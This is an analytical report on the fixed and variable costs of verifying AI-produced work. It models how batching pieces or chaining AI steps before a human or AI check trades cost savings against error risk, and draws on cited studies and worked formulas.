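# Fixed verification costs and the batching of AI-produced work

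## What checking AI work costs, and what a bundle is

Verification, or checking, means deciding whether something an AI system produced is good enough to use. Part of its cost is usually fixed, so it stays the same whether the check covers one piece of work or ten. The rest grows with every piece. People who delegate work to AI can therefore save time by letting several finished pieces pile up and checking them together, as a bundle. But a large bundle is more likely than a small one to contain an error, the error is harder to find, and whoever needs the work waits longer for it.

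Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, an economic theory of how firms divide work between people and AI, illustrate the saving with a data scientist who has five steps to complete: define a business question, find the data, build the analysis, draft a report and present the findings. Suppose AI does the middle three. The data scientist could check the result of each step before the next begins, which makes three checks. Or the data scientist could let AI complete all three steps and read only the report, so that one check covers the data and the analysis as well. Burnham, in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, a plain-language account of the theory from MIT Sloan, explains that each time work returns from AI to a person, somebody has to review and adjust it, which slows the whole workflow.

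Demirer and colleagues assume that the report takes the same effort to verify whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. The added analysis only raises the odds of an error, because AI has more chances to go wrong. This is a strong assumption, since a reader who would trust numbers pulled by a careful colleague may want to go back to the source if AI pulled them. In a footnote, they allow for an overhead on every step that the check covers, and argue that running steps together still saves time as long as the overhead is smaller than what the added step would take by itself.

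Their theory also defines three kinds of step. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, as with the business question and the presentation. It is augmented if AI does it and a person verifies the output, as with the report. It is automated if AI does it and nobody checks the output, as with the data and the analysis. A step can be automated only within a longer run of AI steps, because a person must verify the output of a lone AI step before the work goes on. A checkpoint is any point at which a person checks AI output or does the work. The data scientist who reads only the report has three checkpoints: the question, the report and the presentation.

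### The parts of a check

*Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) describes a person who asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own, to make a worksheet generator keep its line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF. The person leaves for a meeting, and an hour later the agent reports that it has finished. The person then has to find the agent's window again, which is easier than remembering the request, seeing that the agent fixed only the preview, and deciding what to ask for next.

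Hapuarachchi and Edwards build a tool for this problem, but acknowledge that they have no evidence yet that it helps anyone but themselves. The problem predates AI agents. They cite a 2009 study by Parnin and Rugaber of 10,000 recorded programming sessions, in which programmers rarely resumed editing within a minute and usually looked for the task's context first. So before judging an AI's output, a checker has to recall the request and load enough context to understand the answer.

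The next step is inspection, which varies with the type of work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists the tasks involved in checking a scientific paper: identifying the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering assumptions the author may never have written down, testing whether the evidence supports the claims, judging the methods, and keeping track of limitations and contradictions. Some of this can be done by skimming, but Ma argues that most of the labour goes into following the reasoning, because the checker has to rebuild a structure that prose hides.

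*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. When the author was an AI system, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% when the author was human. They also relied less on test coverage for the AI's changes. These results are self-reported, not observed. If they are accurate, the laborious inspection that a reviewer cannot hand to a test suite makes up a larger share of the check when the code comes from AI.

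Then the checker decides: use the work, repair it or send it back. It is possible to skip nearly all of this, and on a stopwatch skipping looks like efficiency. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings behind it, finds two wrong figures, fixes them and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst has let through two escaped errors, errors that reach whoever uses the work, and the cost of finding them now falls on that person. (The twenty-eight minutes between the two analysts are not the price of the check alone, since they include the repairs.)

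The last part is taking responsibility. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for human-authored ones. A software practitioner quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) gives accountability as the reason for checking closely: "I need to look through the result line by line, I'm accountable for it." Outside software, a sales and marketing lead in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which covers small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes doing research even when the output seems quite correct, so as to have reference points for defending it.

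### What the checker pays once and what again

The main fixed costs are recalling a project and restoring its context. A reviewer who has reopened a project, remembered its aim and started its test environment can check a second change without repeating those steps. This holds only when the pieces share a context, as ten fixes to one program do. A reviewer checking ten letters for ten clients has to recall a new context for each one, so reading them all in one afternoon saves little beyond starting one session instead of ten.

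Inspection is the main variable cost, at least where each piece must be checked separately. The decision is a fixed cost if the reviewer must accept or reject the whole bundle, but a variable one if the reviewer can accept some pieces and return others, since a bundle of ten then requires ten decisions. Responsibility can also be either. Settling who will answer for a submission is a fixed cost, but for someone who feels answerable for every line, like the practitioner above, the cost grows with the number of lines.

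Each check of a bundle also incurs the fixed cost. Ma points out that every verifier has to reconstruct the argument, whatever earlier verifiers have done. If three people must each approve the same bundle, it incurs the fixed cost three times.

Four quantities are enough to state the saving. Let *F* be the fixed verification cost, *v* the variable cost that each further piece adds, and *n* the number of pieces in the bundle. In the simplest case (a formula of the author's own, as are the figures below) the check costs *F* + *vn*, and the cost per piece is

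*F*/*n* + *v*.

The fourth quantity is the success probability *q*, the chance that AI does one piece correctly. The error rate *p* is 1 − *q*. Neither appears in the formula yet.

Take *F* = 20 minutes and *v* = 2 minutes.

| Pieces in the bundle | Minutes for the whole check | Minutes per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 10 | 40 | 4 |
| 20 | 60 | 3 |
| 100 | 220 | 2.2 |

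Checking a piece alone takes 22 minutes, while checking it in a bundle of ten takes an average of 4. The average always stays above two minutes, because the checker spends two minutes on each piece in addition to its share of the fixed time. Bundling two pieces achieves half of the maximum possible saving per piece, and bundling ten achieves nine tenths. Going from ten pieces to a hundred saves less than two more minutes per piece, while the number of places where an error could be grows tenfold.

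The straight line is a simplification. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on knowledge discovery through AI, uses a stylised model in which the cost of verifying a candidate result is a base cost multiplied by the candidate's length raised to a power of one or more. If the power is above one, doubling the length more than doubles the effort, as when a checker must compare each part with the others. If the variable part of the example grew as, say, 2*n*^1.5 minutes instead of 2*n*, the cost per piece would fall to about 8.1 minutes at seven pieces and then start to rise. A bundle can therefore be too large even if AI never makes a mistake.

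The time a check takes also depends on the state in which the work arrives. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a second paper from their survey, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) use "reviewability debt" to mean missing rationale, validation and ownership, which the reviewer has to supply. Even a correct change can have a lot of it. The 20 minutes in the example would therefore change with the checker, the piece of work or the state in which it arrives.

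### Chains and sets of separate items

The data scientist's bundle is a chain, in which each step uses the output of the one before and only the last output is checked. A bundle can also be a set of separate items, where no item uses another's output and a person checks them all in one sitting or with one test. Examples are ten briefs on ten companies in the same industry, or ten unrelated bug fixes checked with one run of a test suite.

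Errors affect chains and sets differently. Suppose AI does each piece correctly 95% of the time and its failures are independent of one another. The chance that all ten pieces in a bundle are right is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, for a chain and a set alike. When a set does contain an error, it usually has one bad brief and nine good ones, and on average nine and a half of the ten briefs in a set are usable. In a chain, a mistake at one step carries into every later step, so the final output is wrong in the other 40% of cases. Demirer and colleagues assume the worker reruns the whole chain until it succeeds, so the expected time is the time for one attempt divided by the chance that every step goes right. At 95% per step, even the data scientist's three-step chain gives a sound report only about 86% of the time.

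Inspection costs, by contrast, favor chains over sets. Nobody opens a chain's intermediate outputs, so an additional step can add almost nothing to the cost of checking, and in the model of Demirer and colleagues it adds nothing (*v* is zero). A person who reads a set has to check each piece, because a brief on one company is no evidence about the figures in another. For a set, *v* therefore stays well above zero unless a single test can cover all the pieces, and a failed test then shows that something is wrong but not which piece is at fault. Finding the fault in a chain is even harder, because a wrong number in the report may have come from the data, the analysis or the drafting.

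Real work mixes sets and chains. A manager who sits down on Friday with five AI-written reports, each produced by its own run from data to draft, is checking a set of chains. Adding a sixth report, or adding a fourth step to each report, gives the manager more to check in that sitting. A failure in the sixth report leaves the other five intact, but a failure in an added step spoils the report it feeds, even if the earlier steps were done well.

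### Where the idea comes from

Harris (1913), in *How Many Parts to Make at Once*, studied an earlier version of this problem, in which a manufacturer must prepare the machinery before making each lot of a product. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, explains that as the lot grows, the set-up cost per unit falls and the cost of carrying the inventory rises, so the best lot size is the one that minimizes their sum. The abstract printed with Harris's article wrongly said that carrying costs set a maximum lot size and set-up costs a minimum, as if each fixed a limit by itself. Erlenkotter suspects that an editor who had not understood the problem was responsible. With AI work, recall and context take the place of the set-up, and finished work waiting to be checked takes the place of the inventory. The same mistake is easy to make here, but no fixed number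 of pieces is enough to justify a check or too many for one, because the best number changes whenever either cost does. Harris's model does not account for a mistake in one part that ruins the others.

That element comes from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Kremer's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. In his model, a product needs *n* tasks, and *q* is the expected share of the product's full value that remains after a given worker does a given task. Expected output depends on all the *q*'s multiplied together, so one poor performance lowers the value of every good one, and two mediocre workers cannot replace one reliable worker. Kremer used this to explain wages and the wealth of nations. Demirer and colleagues describe their set-up as conceptually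 close to his, with AI's chance of success in place of a worker's skill. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defect before anyone wastes more effort on it. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Looking over the canvas was a checkpoint that took him time whether or not he found a fault.

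The third source is writing on AI from 2026, which describes work that has become easy to produce but not to check. Ma describes this for scientific papers, Rahman and colleagues for code, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, for the whole economy. When a report took a week to write, twenty minutes of getting ready to read it hardly mattered. Now that AI can draft one in a few minutes, those twenty minutes can take more human time than any other part of the job, so it is worth considering whether to spread them over more work.

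Each piece added to a bundle lowers the share of *F* that the others carry but raises the chance that something in the bundle is wrong. The right bundle size depends on this tradeoff. Some cost always remains at that size, because a user who keeps checking would have one check to do even if the AI never erred. That remaining cost of a single check is the verification floor.

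## Measuring the fixed and the growing part of a check

The duration of a single check reveals neither *F* nor *v*. If a reviewer spends 40 minutes on ten letters, half of that time may have gone into getting ready, or almost none of it. To separate the two parts, one has to change the number of pieces and see how the cost responds. The procedure is to check bundles of at least three sizes, filled with similar work, to record what each check cost and which errors it missed, and then to fit the line

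cost of one check = *F* + *vn*.

Timing bundles of two different sizes is enough to draw the line. If a bundle of two takes 24 minutes to check and a bundle of ten takes 40, the eight extra pieces added 16 minutes, so *v* is 2 minutes and *F* is the remaining 20. A third size tests whether the line fits. On this line, a bundle of five should take 30 minutes. If such bundles take 45, checking time does not grow in a straight line with bundle size, and 20 minutes is a poor estimate of *F*.

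Often only the total for *N* pieces checked in *S* sessions is available. That total is *FS* + *vN*, where *F* is the fixed amount per session and *v* is the amount each piece adds. Splitting the same work into more sessions adds *F* for each extra session and leaves *vN* unchanged. The record should include missed errors, since the total can fall simply because the checking got worse.

### An AI checker in sessions of different sizes

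In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with an AI system as the checker. It reviewed spreadsheets and slides that AI agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuation models and merger analyses. Each task had a rubric of 67 to 128 criteria that the work either meets or does not, for a total of 2,464 criteria. Two practising bankers judged every criterion and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements, which gave the researchers a set of correct answers.

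Their checker, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files, runs code on them and returns "met" or "unmet" for each criterion, with its evidence. The researchers varied how many criteria Gandalf handled in one session and recorded the model fees for a full pass through the 24 tasks.

About two thirds of the criteria were met, so a checker that approved everything would be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore score the checker by F1 on the unmet criteria:

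F1 = 2 × faults caught / (2 × faults caught + faults missed + false alarms).

Scores range from 0 for a checker that approves everything to 1 for a perfect one. With two sessions per task, Gandalf on average caught 716 of the 831 unmet criteria, missed 115 and raised 111 false alarms, for a score of 1,432/1,658, or 0.864.

In the table below, the batch sizes, F1 scores and costs per pass come from Dücker and colleagues. The other columns are this report's calculations, which assume that no session spans two tasks and add half a session per task for a partly full last batch. At a batch size of 64, nothing is added because every rubric needs exactly two sessions.

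| Criteria per session | F1 | Cost per pass | Cents per criterion | Sessions per pass | Cents per session | Cents per session on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 | 2.92 | 628 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 | 1.75 | 320 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 | 1.04 | 166 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 | 0.63 | 89 | 17.4 | 16.9 |
| about 51 | 0.862 | $10.16 | 0.41 | 48 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
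| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 | 0.40 | 48 | 20.6 | 21.1 |

Going from 4 criteria per session to 64 cuts the cost of a pass to about a seventh. Dücker and colleagues attribute this to the judge reusing files it has already inspected instead of opening them again for each criterion. The last two rows both use two sessions per task and differ only in whether the rubric splits into equal halves or into 64 criteria and a remainder.

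The fitted line has an *F* of about 11.9 cents per session and a *v* of about 0.18 cents per criterion. Starting a session therefore costs as much as grading about 66 criteria once it is running. *F* makes up 94% of the fitted cost at four criteria per session and 56% at two sessions per task.

The line's errors follow a pattern, with estimates 10% too high at 4 criteria per session, 6% too low at 16 and 3% too low at 32. Chance variation looks smaller than the largest of these errors, since the two-session setting cost $10.16 in this experiment and $9.81 in another part of the paper, a difference of about 3.5%. The cost of a session seems to rise more slowly as sessions grow, since each additional criterion adds about half a cent between the two smallest sizes and about 0.15 cents beyond 16. The estimate of *F* would therefore be 9 cents from the small sessions alone and 13 cents from the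 large ones alone.

A likely explanation is that the work of opening files increases with the first several criteria and then levels off. Four criteria may involve only one spreadsheet, but sixteen will probably involve most of the files, and any criterion added after that usually concerns a file that is already open. Logs of the files opened in each session would show whether this is correct.

A different formula with two constants, 7.9 cents times the fourth root of the number of criteria, comes within 4% at every size tested. The choice of formula matters most outside the tested range. For a session with a single criterion, the line predicts 12 cents and the curve predicts 8, so an experiment meant to measure the cost of a lone check should include some.

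Accuracy changed less than cost did. F1 was highest at 16 criteria per session, and Dücker and colleagues conclude that smaller sessions add expense without improving F1. They give no margins of error for the batch sizes. The two-session setting scored 0.862 here and 0.864 elsewhere in the paper, so the gap of 0.006 between sessions of 8 and 16 may be noise, while the drop of 0.022 from 16 to 64 is less likely to be. If misses and false alarms stay roughly equal in number, that drop means about 37 more wrong verdicts per pass, in return for a saving of $15.85, or about 43 cents per extra mistake. The larger sessions are worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than that.

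These values of *F* and *v* do not carry over to other checkers or other work. With two sessions per task in every case, a pass cost between $6.16 and $49.46, depending on the model behind Gandalf. On a second collection of tasks, personal errands such as managing schedules and booking services, Gandalf graded 396 criteria in 24 sessions for $7.68. This works out to 32 cents per session, about twice what the banking line predicts for sessions of that size.

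The paper also compares Gandalf with RewardKit, a similar checker that puts the whole rubric into one session. Across four models, RewardKit cost 24 to 44% less on the banking tasks, and its F1 was measurably lower with only one of them, by 0.012. The line predicts that using one session per task instead of two would save 28%. But the two programs also differ in their prompts and how they call the model, so the agreement only hints that the largest sessions in the table were not yet too large.

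The pieces in this experiment are questions about one body of work, so they share their context.

### Batches that share nothing

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI verifiers that are called several times on the same item, with the verdicts combined by vote. An appendix lists the cost per item at four batch sizes, in units of one verifier call, and the figures at first seem contradictory.

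| Batch size | Batches processed at once | Cost per item | Items per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.52 | 0.279 | 3.57 s |
| 8 | 2 | 4.41 | 0.973 | 2.91 s |
| 32 | 4 | 4.27 | 2.684 | 3.84 s |
| 64 | 8 | 4.24 | 3.148 | 5.62 s |

Going from single items to batches of 64 lowers the cost per item by only 6%. However, Hu and colleagues batched only the scheduling. They kept the verifiers and the output format the same and changed how many items the system handled together and in parallel. The cost at batch size one matches that of a procedure averaging 4.69 calls per item, so a batch of 64 still means about 300 calls. They describe no material that the items share. Throughput rose elevenfold, as one would expect from running more calls at the same time.

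Even the 6% saving does not fit the pattern of a fixed cost spread over more items. If each batch carried a fixed cost, a batch of eight would remove seven eighths of it from each item, and the cost per item would fall to 4.27. The table gives 4.41, so well under half of the eventual saving has appeared at that size. Parallel processing increases with batch size and could account for the rest.

The figures fit the explanation that putting items into one queue saves little unless they share context, but the experiment doesn't test this because it has no arm in which items share context. The figures are also less trustworthy than those of Dücker and colleagues, because the appendix describes the runs behind them only briefly and still contains instructions to its writers on what the final paragraph should say.

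A proper test would keep the checker and the session size the same and vary only the source of the criteria. Some sessions would each check 32 criteria from a single banking task, and others would each check one criterion from each of 32 tasks. If the saving comes from shared files, a mixed session should cost nearly as much as checking its 32 criteria in separate sessions.

Until someone runs it, the best evidence comes from Dücker and colleagues' comparison of Gandalf with AutoRubric, a checker that shares nothing between criteria. AutoRubric makes a separate call for each criterion and sends the full record of the agent's work every time. With the model GPT-5.4, checking one banking task this way cost $189, because each request contained about 357,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Gandalf checked all 24 tasks with the same model for $49.46. On the errands, AutoRubric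 with a cheaper model cost $1.43 a pass, less than a fifth of Gandalf's cost. Separate checks are expensive when each request contains a lot of text, but can otherwise be the cheaper choice.

Shared context alone does not guarantee large savings from batching, either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges that receive a whole rubric in one request with the same judges given one criterion at a time. Judging criteria separately cost only 1.82 times as much for a model called Luna and 1.56 times as much for DeepSeek. The paper's explanation is that a judge writes out an answer for every criterion either way, and this writing accounts for much of the cost. In this report's terms, *v* is large compared with *F*.

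Caching had also already removed part of *F*, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored. Without that discount, the ratio would have been 2.36 for Luna and 1.83 for DeepSeek. Anything that makes reloading the context cheaper reduces what a bundle can save.

Accuracy also depends on the type of work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that when a judge handles several criteria in one call, the changes in accuracy are small and mixed for AI-written research, but the loss is much larger for coding work by AI agents. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, judging criteria one at a time made a significant difference in only two of 27 comparisons, where it raised accuracy by about six percentage points. A batch size that is safe for one type of work may therefore be too large for another, and fitting cost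 alone would not reveal this.

### Rival assumptions about growth

Theoretical papers mostly assume, rather than measure, how the cost of a check grows. The main possibilities lead to very different advice, as the table shows for *n* equal pieces or steps.

| Assumption | Cost of the check | Cost per piece as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (Demirer and colleagues, main model) | *F* | Falls towards zero |
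| Constant plus an overhead per step (their footnote) | *F* + *vn* | Falls towards *v* |
| Power of length (*NOVA*) | *cn*^β, with β at least 1 | Stays level or rises |
| Capped share of the work | *sn* up to a ceiling | Stays level, then falls |

The constant in the main model of Demirer and colleagues includes the time a worker spends telling the AI what to do, as well as the time spent checking. A measurement that starts when the output arrives would therefore be lower than this constant.

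The formula in *NOVA* has no fixed part to spread over more pieces. If a bundle of ten pieces counts as one candidate ten times as long, checking it costs the same as checking the pieces separately when β is 1 and more when β is above 1, so bundling never saves anything. The calculation in *NOVA* of how many candidates a budget can cover also includes the full average cost of verification for each one.

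The capped share resembles a planning rule: a manager might allow a tenth of the time the work would take by hand, but count at most four hours of work. The check then never takes more than 24 minutes, and work beyond the fourth hour appears to add no checking time. But the check may stop growing only because the reviewer stops looking at that point.

In Dücker and colleagues' data, the cost of a session rose about 1.8-fold while the number of criteria in it rose 13-fold. This pattern is closest to *F* + *vn* with a bend, rather than constant or proportional to length. It does not refute either theory, because the experiment varied the number of questions about finished work while the steps behind the work and its length stayed the same.

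Testing whether checking time is constant or grows with the number of AI steps would require data in which the number of steps varies separately from the length and type of the report. Researchers could give reviewers reports of the same length and type, with one, two, three or five unchecked AI steps behind them, and tell the reviewers which steps AI had done. If Demirer and colleagues are right, the checking time should not change. If it rises by the same amount with each step, that amount is the overhead in their footnote. It would also help to record whether reviewers open the intermediate files, since a reviewer who goes back to the source data is doing several checks instead of one.

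A test of the exponent on length would hold the number of steps constant and vary the length of the output. If *NOVA*'s formula holds, doubling the length should at least double the checking time. If the time less than doubles, the formula probably leaves out a fixed part. Testing the capped share requires some very long outputs, to show whether checking time levels off, and planted errors, to show whether detection falls at the same length.

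### Timing human reviewers

None of these figures gives a value of *F* for people. Hu and colleagues report human review times, from 2.18 minutes per item where the AI verifiers had agreed clearly to 3.41 minutes where they had failed. These are averages per item, and the number of items per sitting did not vary, so they cannot be used to separate *F* from *v*. They do show how much difficulty affects review time. If the harder items were in the larger bundles, a reviewer's *v* would look larger than it is.

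A study should therefore assign pieces to bundles at random and have every reviewer check bundles of every size, including single pieces. It should time reviewers from when they turn away from other work until they sign off, so that *F* includes the time spent recalling the request. Each sitting should use a project that the reviewer doesn't know or hasn't touched for some time. Otherwise the reviewer will still remember the context from the last sitting, and the study will underestimate *F*.

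The software can also record when the reviewer gives each verdict. The time before the reviewer opens the first piece is a direct estimate of preparation time, which can be compared with the *F* from the fitted line. If *F* is much larger, reviewers are probably picking up shared context while they read. If the time per piece falls over a sitting, the reviewer may be learning the material or getting careless, and planted errors help to tell which. Sittings in which the reviewer finds an error need a separate analysis, because tracing the error takes extra time.

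It is worth splitting *F* itself into two parts, the time *s* to start a sitting and the time *g* to load one context (the derivation is the author's own). If all the pieces come from one project, the check costs

*s* + *g* + *vn*.

If every piece comes from a different project, it costs

*s* + (*g* + *v*)*n*.

Measuring both kinds of sitting gives all three quantities, since the two slopes differ by *g*. Suppose *s* is 5 minutes, *g* is 15 and *v* is 2. Ten separate checks take 220 minutes. In a single sitting, ten pieces take 40 minutes if they all come from one project and 175 if each comes from a different project. A study that used only pieces from one project would report an *F* of 20 minutes, and a manager who applied that figure to unrelated work would expect four times the actual saving from bundling.

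A modest number of sittings can be enough. Suppose reviewers check *m* bundles of one piece and *m* bundles of ten, and the times at each size have a standard deviation of σ. The estimate of *F* then has a standard error of about 1.12σ/√*m*. If σ is 6 minutes and *m* is 20, the standard error is 1.5 minutes, which is small enough to distinguish an *F* of 20 minutes from one of 15. Times for larger bundles will probably vary more, so the real error would be somewhat greater. Checking whether the line is straight requires another set of sittings with a third bundle size, such as four pieces.

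## How many consecutive steps to run before one check

Demirer and colleagues' formula for the cost of a chain of steps accounts for both the saving from fewer checks and the added risk of failure. The chain length that minimizes this cost depends heavily on what the person does after finding an error.

### The cost of a chain

One attempt at a chain costs the person one check of the last step's output, *F*. The attempt succeeds only if every step does. If the steps fail independently, the chance of that is the product of their success probabilities:

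*Q* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

After a failed check, AI runs the whole chain again. There is always a first attempt. A second follows with probability 1 − *Q*, a third with probability (1 − *Q*)^2, and so on. These terms add up to an average of 1/*Q* attempts, so the expected cost of the chain is

*F*/*Q*.

The data scientist's three AI steps each have a 95% chance of success, and a check takes 20 minutes. Running the steps as a chain with one check at the end takes an average of 20/0.857, or about 23 minutes, of checking. Checking each step separately takes about 63. Even an analysis that would take hours to verify by itself adds to the chain's checking time only by making the chain more likely to fail.

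If all the steps are equally reliable, *Q* is *q*^*n* and the cost per step is

*F*/(*nq*^*n*).

To find the cheapest length, take the logarithm, ln *F* − ln *n* − *n* ln *q*, and set its slope in *n* to zero. This gives

*n* = 1/(−ln *q*).

For a reliable AI, the best chain length is close to 1/*p*, the average number of steps up to and including its first mistake. At *q* = 0.9 the formula gives 9.5, and chains of 9 and 10 steps are exactly tied. At *q* = 0.99 it gives 99.5, with a tie between 99 and 100. *F* does not appear in the formula, so a check that takes an hour leads to the same chain length as one that takes a minute. This is because the calculation counts only the checks, so doubling *F* doubles the figure for every chain length.

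At the best length, *q*^*n* equals 1/*e*, so only about 37% of attempts succeed and a chain takes 2.7 attempts on average. This high failure rate is acceptable because a failed attempt only requires another check here, so the best length is the one that yields the most good steps per check on average. At *q* = 0.9, a five-step chain succeeds 59% of the time and yields 2.95 steps per check. A nine-step chain succeeds only 39% of the time but yields 3.49. If a check takes 20 minutes, the short chain needs 6.8 minutes of checking per good step and the long one needs 5.7.

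The curve is also quite flat near its lowest point, so anyone who wants fewer failures can shorten the chain at little extra cost. A seven-step chain costs only 4% more per step than a nine-step one and succeeds 48% of the time.

### When every step adds to the check

The formula changes if the check has a variable part as well. In the following extension, which is the author's own, one attempt costs *F* + *vn*, and the cost per step is

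(*F*/*n* + *v*)/*q*^*n*.

With *F* = 20 minutes, *v* = 2 minutes and *q* = 0.95, the results are as follows.

| Steps in the chain | Minutes for one check | Attempts that succeed | Average attempts | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 95% | 1.05 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 30 | 77% | 1.29 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 60% | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 36% | 2.79 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 80 | 21% | 4.66 | 12.4 |

The best length is now 10 steps, about half of the 19 or 20 that the simpler formula gives for the same AI. Each attempt at a long chain has become expensive, and the person pays for the extra checking again after every failure. In general, setting the slope to zero gives

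*n* = (*F*/2*v*) × (√(1 + 4*v*/(*F* × (−ln *q*))) − 1).

*F* now affects the best length, which drops to about 6 steps if *F* falls from 20 minutes to 5 and rises to about 13 if *F* rises to 60 minutes. Small errors in the estimates matter little, since any length from 8 to 12 steps takes within 2% of the minimum time in the example.

### Whether to add one more step

Most real workflows don't consist of identical steps, so it helps to have a rule for a single step. Suppose a chain has an expected cost of *C*, and AI would do the next step correctly with probability *q*. Adding the step raises the cost from *C* to *C*/*q*. It is therefore worth adding if

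*C* × (1/*q* − 1)

is less than the cost of doing that step separately, either by hand or with AI and a check of its own. With a fixed 20-minute check, a chain of ten steps at 95% has an expected cost of 33 minutes. An eleventh step of the same reliability adds 1.8 minutes, which is a bargain if it takes five minutes by hand. A step at which AI succeeds only half the time would double the cost and add another 33 minutes.

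"Separately" has to mean by the fastest alternative. Suppose the step takes five minutes by hand. Ending the chain and starting another is faster, because a chain of the best length works out to only 2.8 minutes per step. Using 2.8 minutes in the rule stops the chain at the best length, 19 or 20 steps, while using five minutes would extend it to 31.

The rule needs another term if each step also lengthens the check. In the example with *v* = 2, extending a ten-step chain to eleven steps adds 3.5 minutes in extra failures and another 3.5 in checking, because the person spends the two extra minutes on every attempt. The condition in Demirer and colleagues' footnote, that the overhead be smaller than the time the step takes by itself, is therefore too lenient. A step that takes five minutes by hand meets this condition, but including it in the chain would add seven minutes.

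One of the paper's proofs also gives a simple procedure. The firm adds steps to a chain while the chain's chance of success stays above a cut-off, then starts a new chain. If doing the steps by hand takes less time than one check, the firm does them by hand. The procedure's cost is within a constant factor of the optimum. For equal steps and a fixed check, the cut-off that minimizes cost is the 37% above.

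### Do failures multiply?

The calculations so far treat each step as an independent risk. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole tasks. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of work, measured by how long the work would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the half-life. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The author calculates that the best chain with a fixed check is 1.44 half-lives long.

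Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, a change of mind that would favor running more steps before each check. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but argues that a curve of success against task length cannot establish it. The same curve could appear because the risk falls within each task or because tasks differ in difficulty and mostly easy ones survive to the longer lengths.

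The curve can be misleading when it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose AI succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all tasks and at 90% in the other half. Then 63% of runs get through the first ten steps, and 75% of those get through the next ten. The risk of failure per step appears to fall, although it is constant within every task. Someone who therefore assumed that a hard task gets safer after ten steps would let it run too long before checking it.

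Averages also hide the cost of repetition. Over twenty steps, 47% of runs in this example succeed, which suggests about 2.1 attempts per chain. The true average is 4.7, because easy chains need 1.2 attempts and hard ones need 8.2. A sensible user gives up on repeating a chain after the second or third failure and shortens it or does part of it by hand. (*Within-task hazards of AI agents* proposes running the same tasks repeatedly, which separates hard tasks from risky steps.)

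*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) is the most direct test of whether success rates multiply across steps. It gives agents segments of a workflow both alone and in chains. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of segments alone. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. The paper gives two reasons for the difference. A model that can handle the early segments of a workflow can usually handle the later ones, so failures cluster in certain workflows. The grading also covers only the final segment and any earlier results that later work depends on, so some earlier mistakes do not count.

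The second reason makes the figure more relevant to someone who needs only the final output than to someone who will also use the intermediate results. A success rate of 72.7% over twenty segments corresponds to 98.4% per segment. With a fixed check, that per-segment rate would raise the best length from 19 segments to about 63, though this extrapolates far beyond the chains in the test.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Across ten models and 23,392 runs, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones, which for most of the models was a steeper drop than multiplying success rates across steps would predict. Average success then levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. The paper attributes the steep drop to persistent errors, since an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it.

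This explanation is doubtful because, for a given error rate per step, clustering the errors leaves more runs free of them. If ten steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, 95% of runs have no errors, compared with 60% if the steps fail independently. A success rate that falls faster than multiplying the per-step rates would predict therefore suggests that the error rate per step is higher in longer tasks. The paper's data fit this reading. The share of runs in which the model DeepSeek V3 failed early rose from 2% on short tasks to 11% on very long ones, so the long tasks seem to have been harder from the start.

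Errors do make further errors more likely, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence that after an agent departs from the usual sequence of tool calls, its next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. It also cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could account for part of this drop.

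In practice, it is better to measure *Q* for whole chains than to calculate it from single steps. Someone could run the same kind of work in chains of 5, 10 and 20 steps, record the share of chains of each length that come out right, and use those shares in place of *q*^*n*. The formula for the cost per step still holds as long as a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one.

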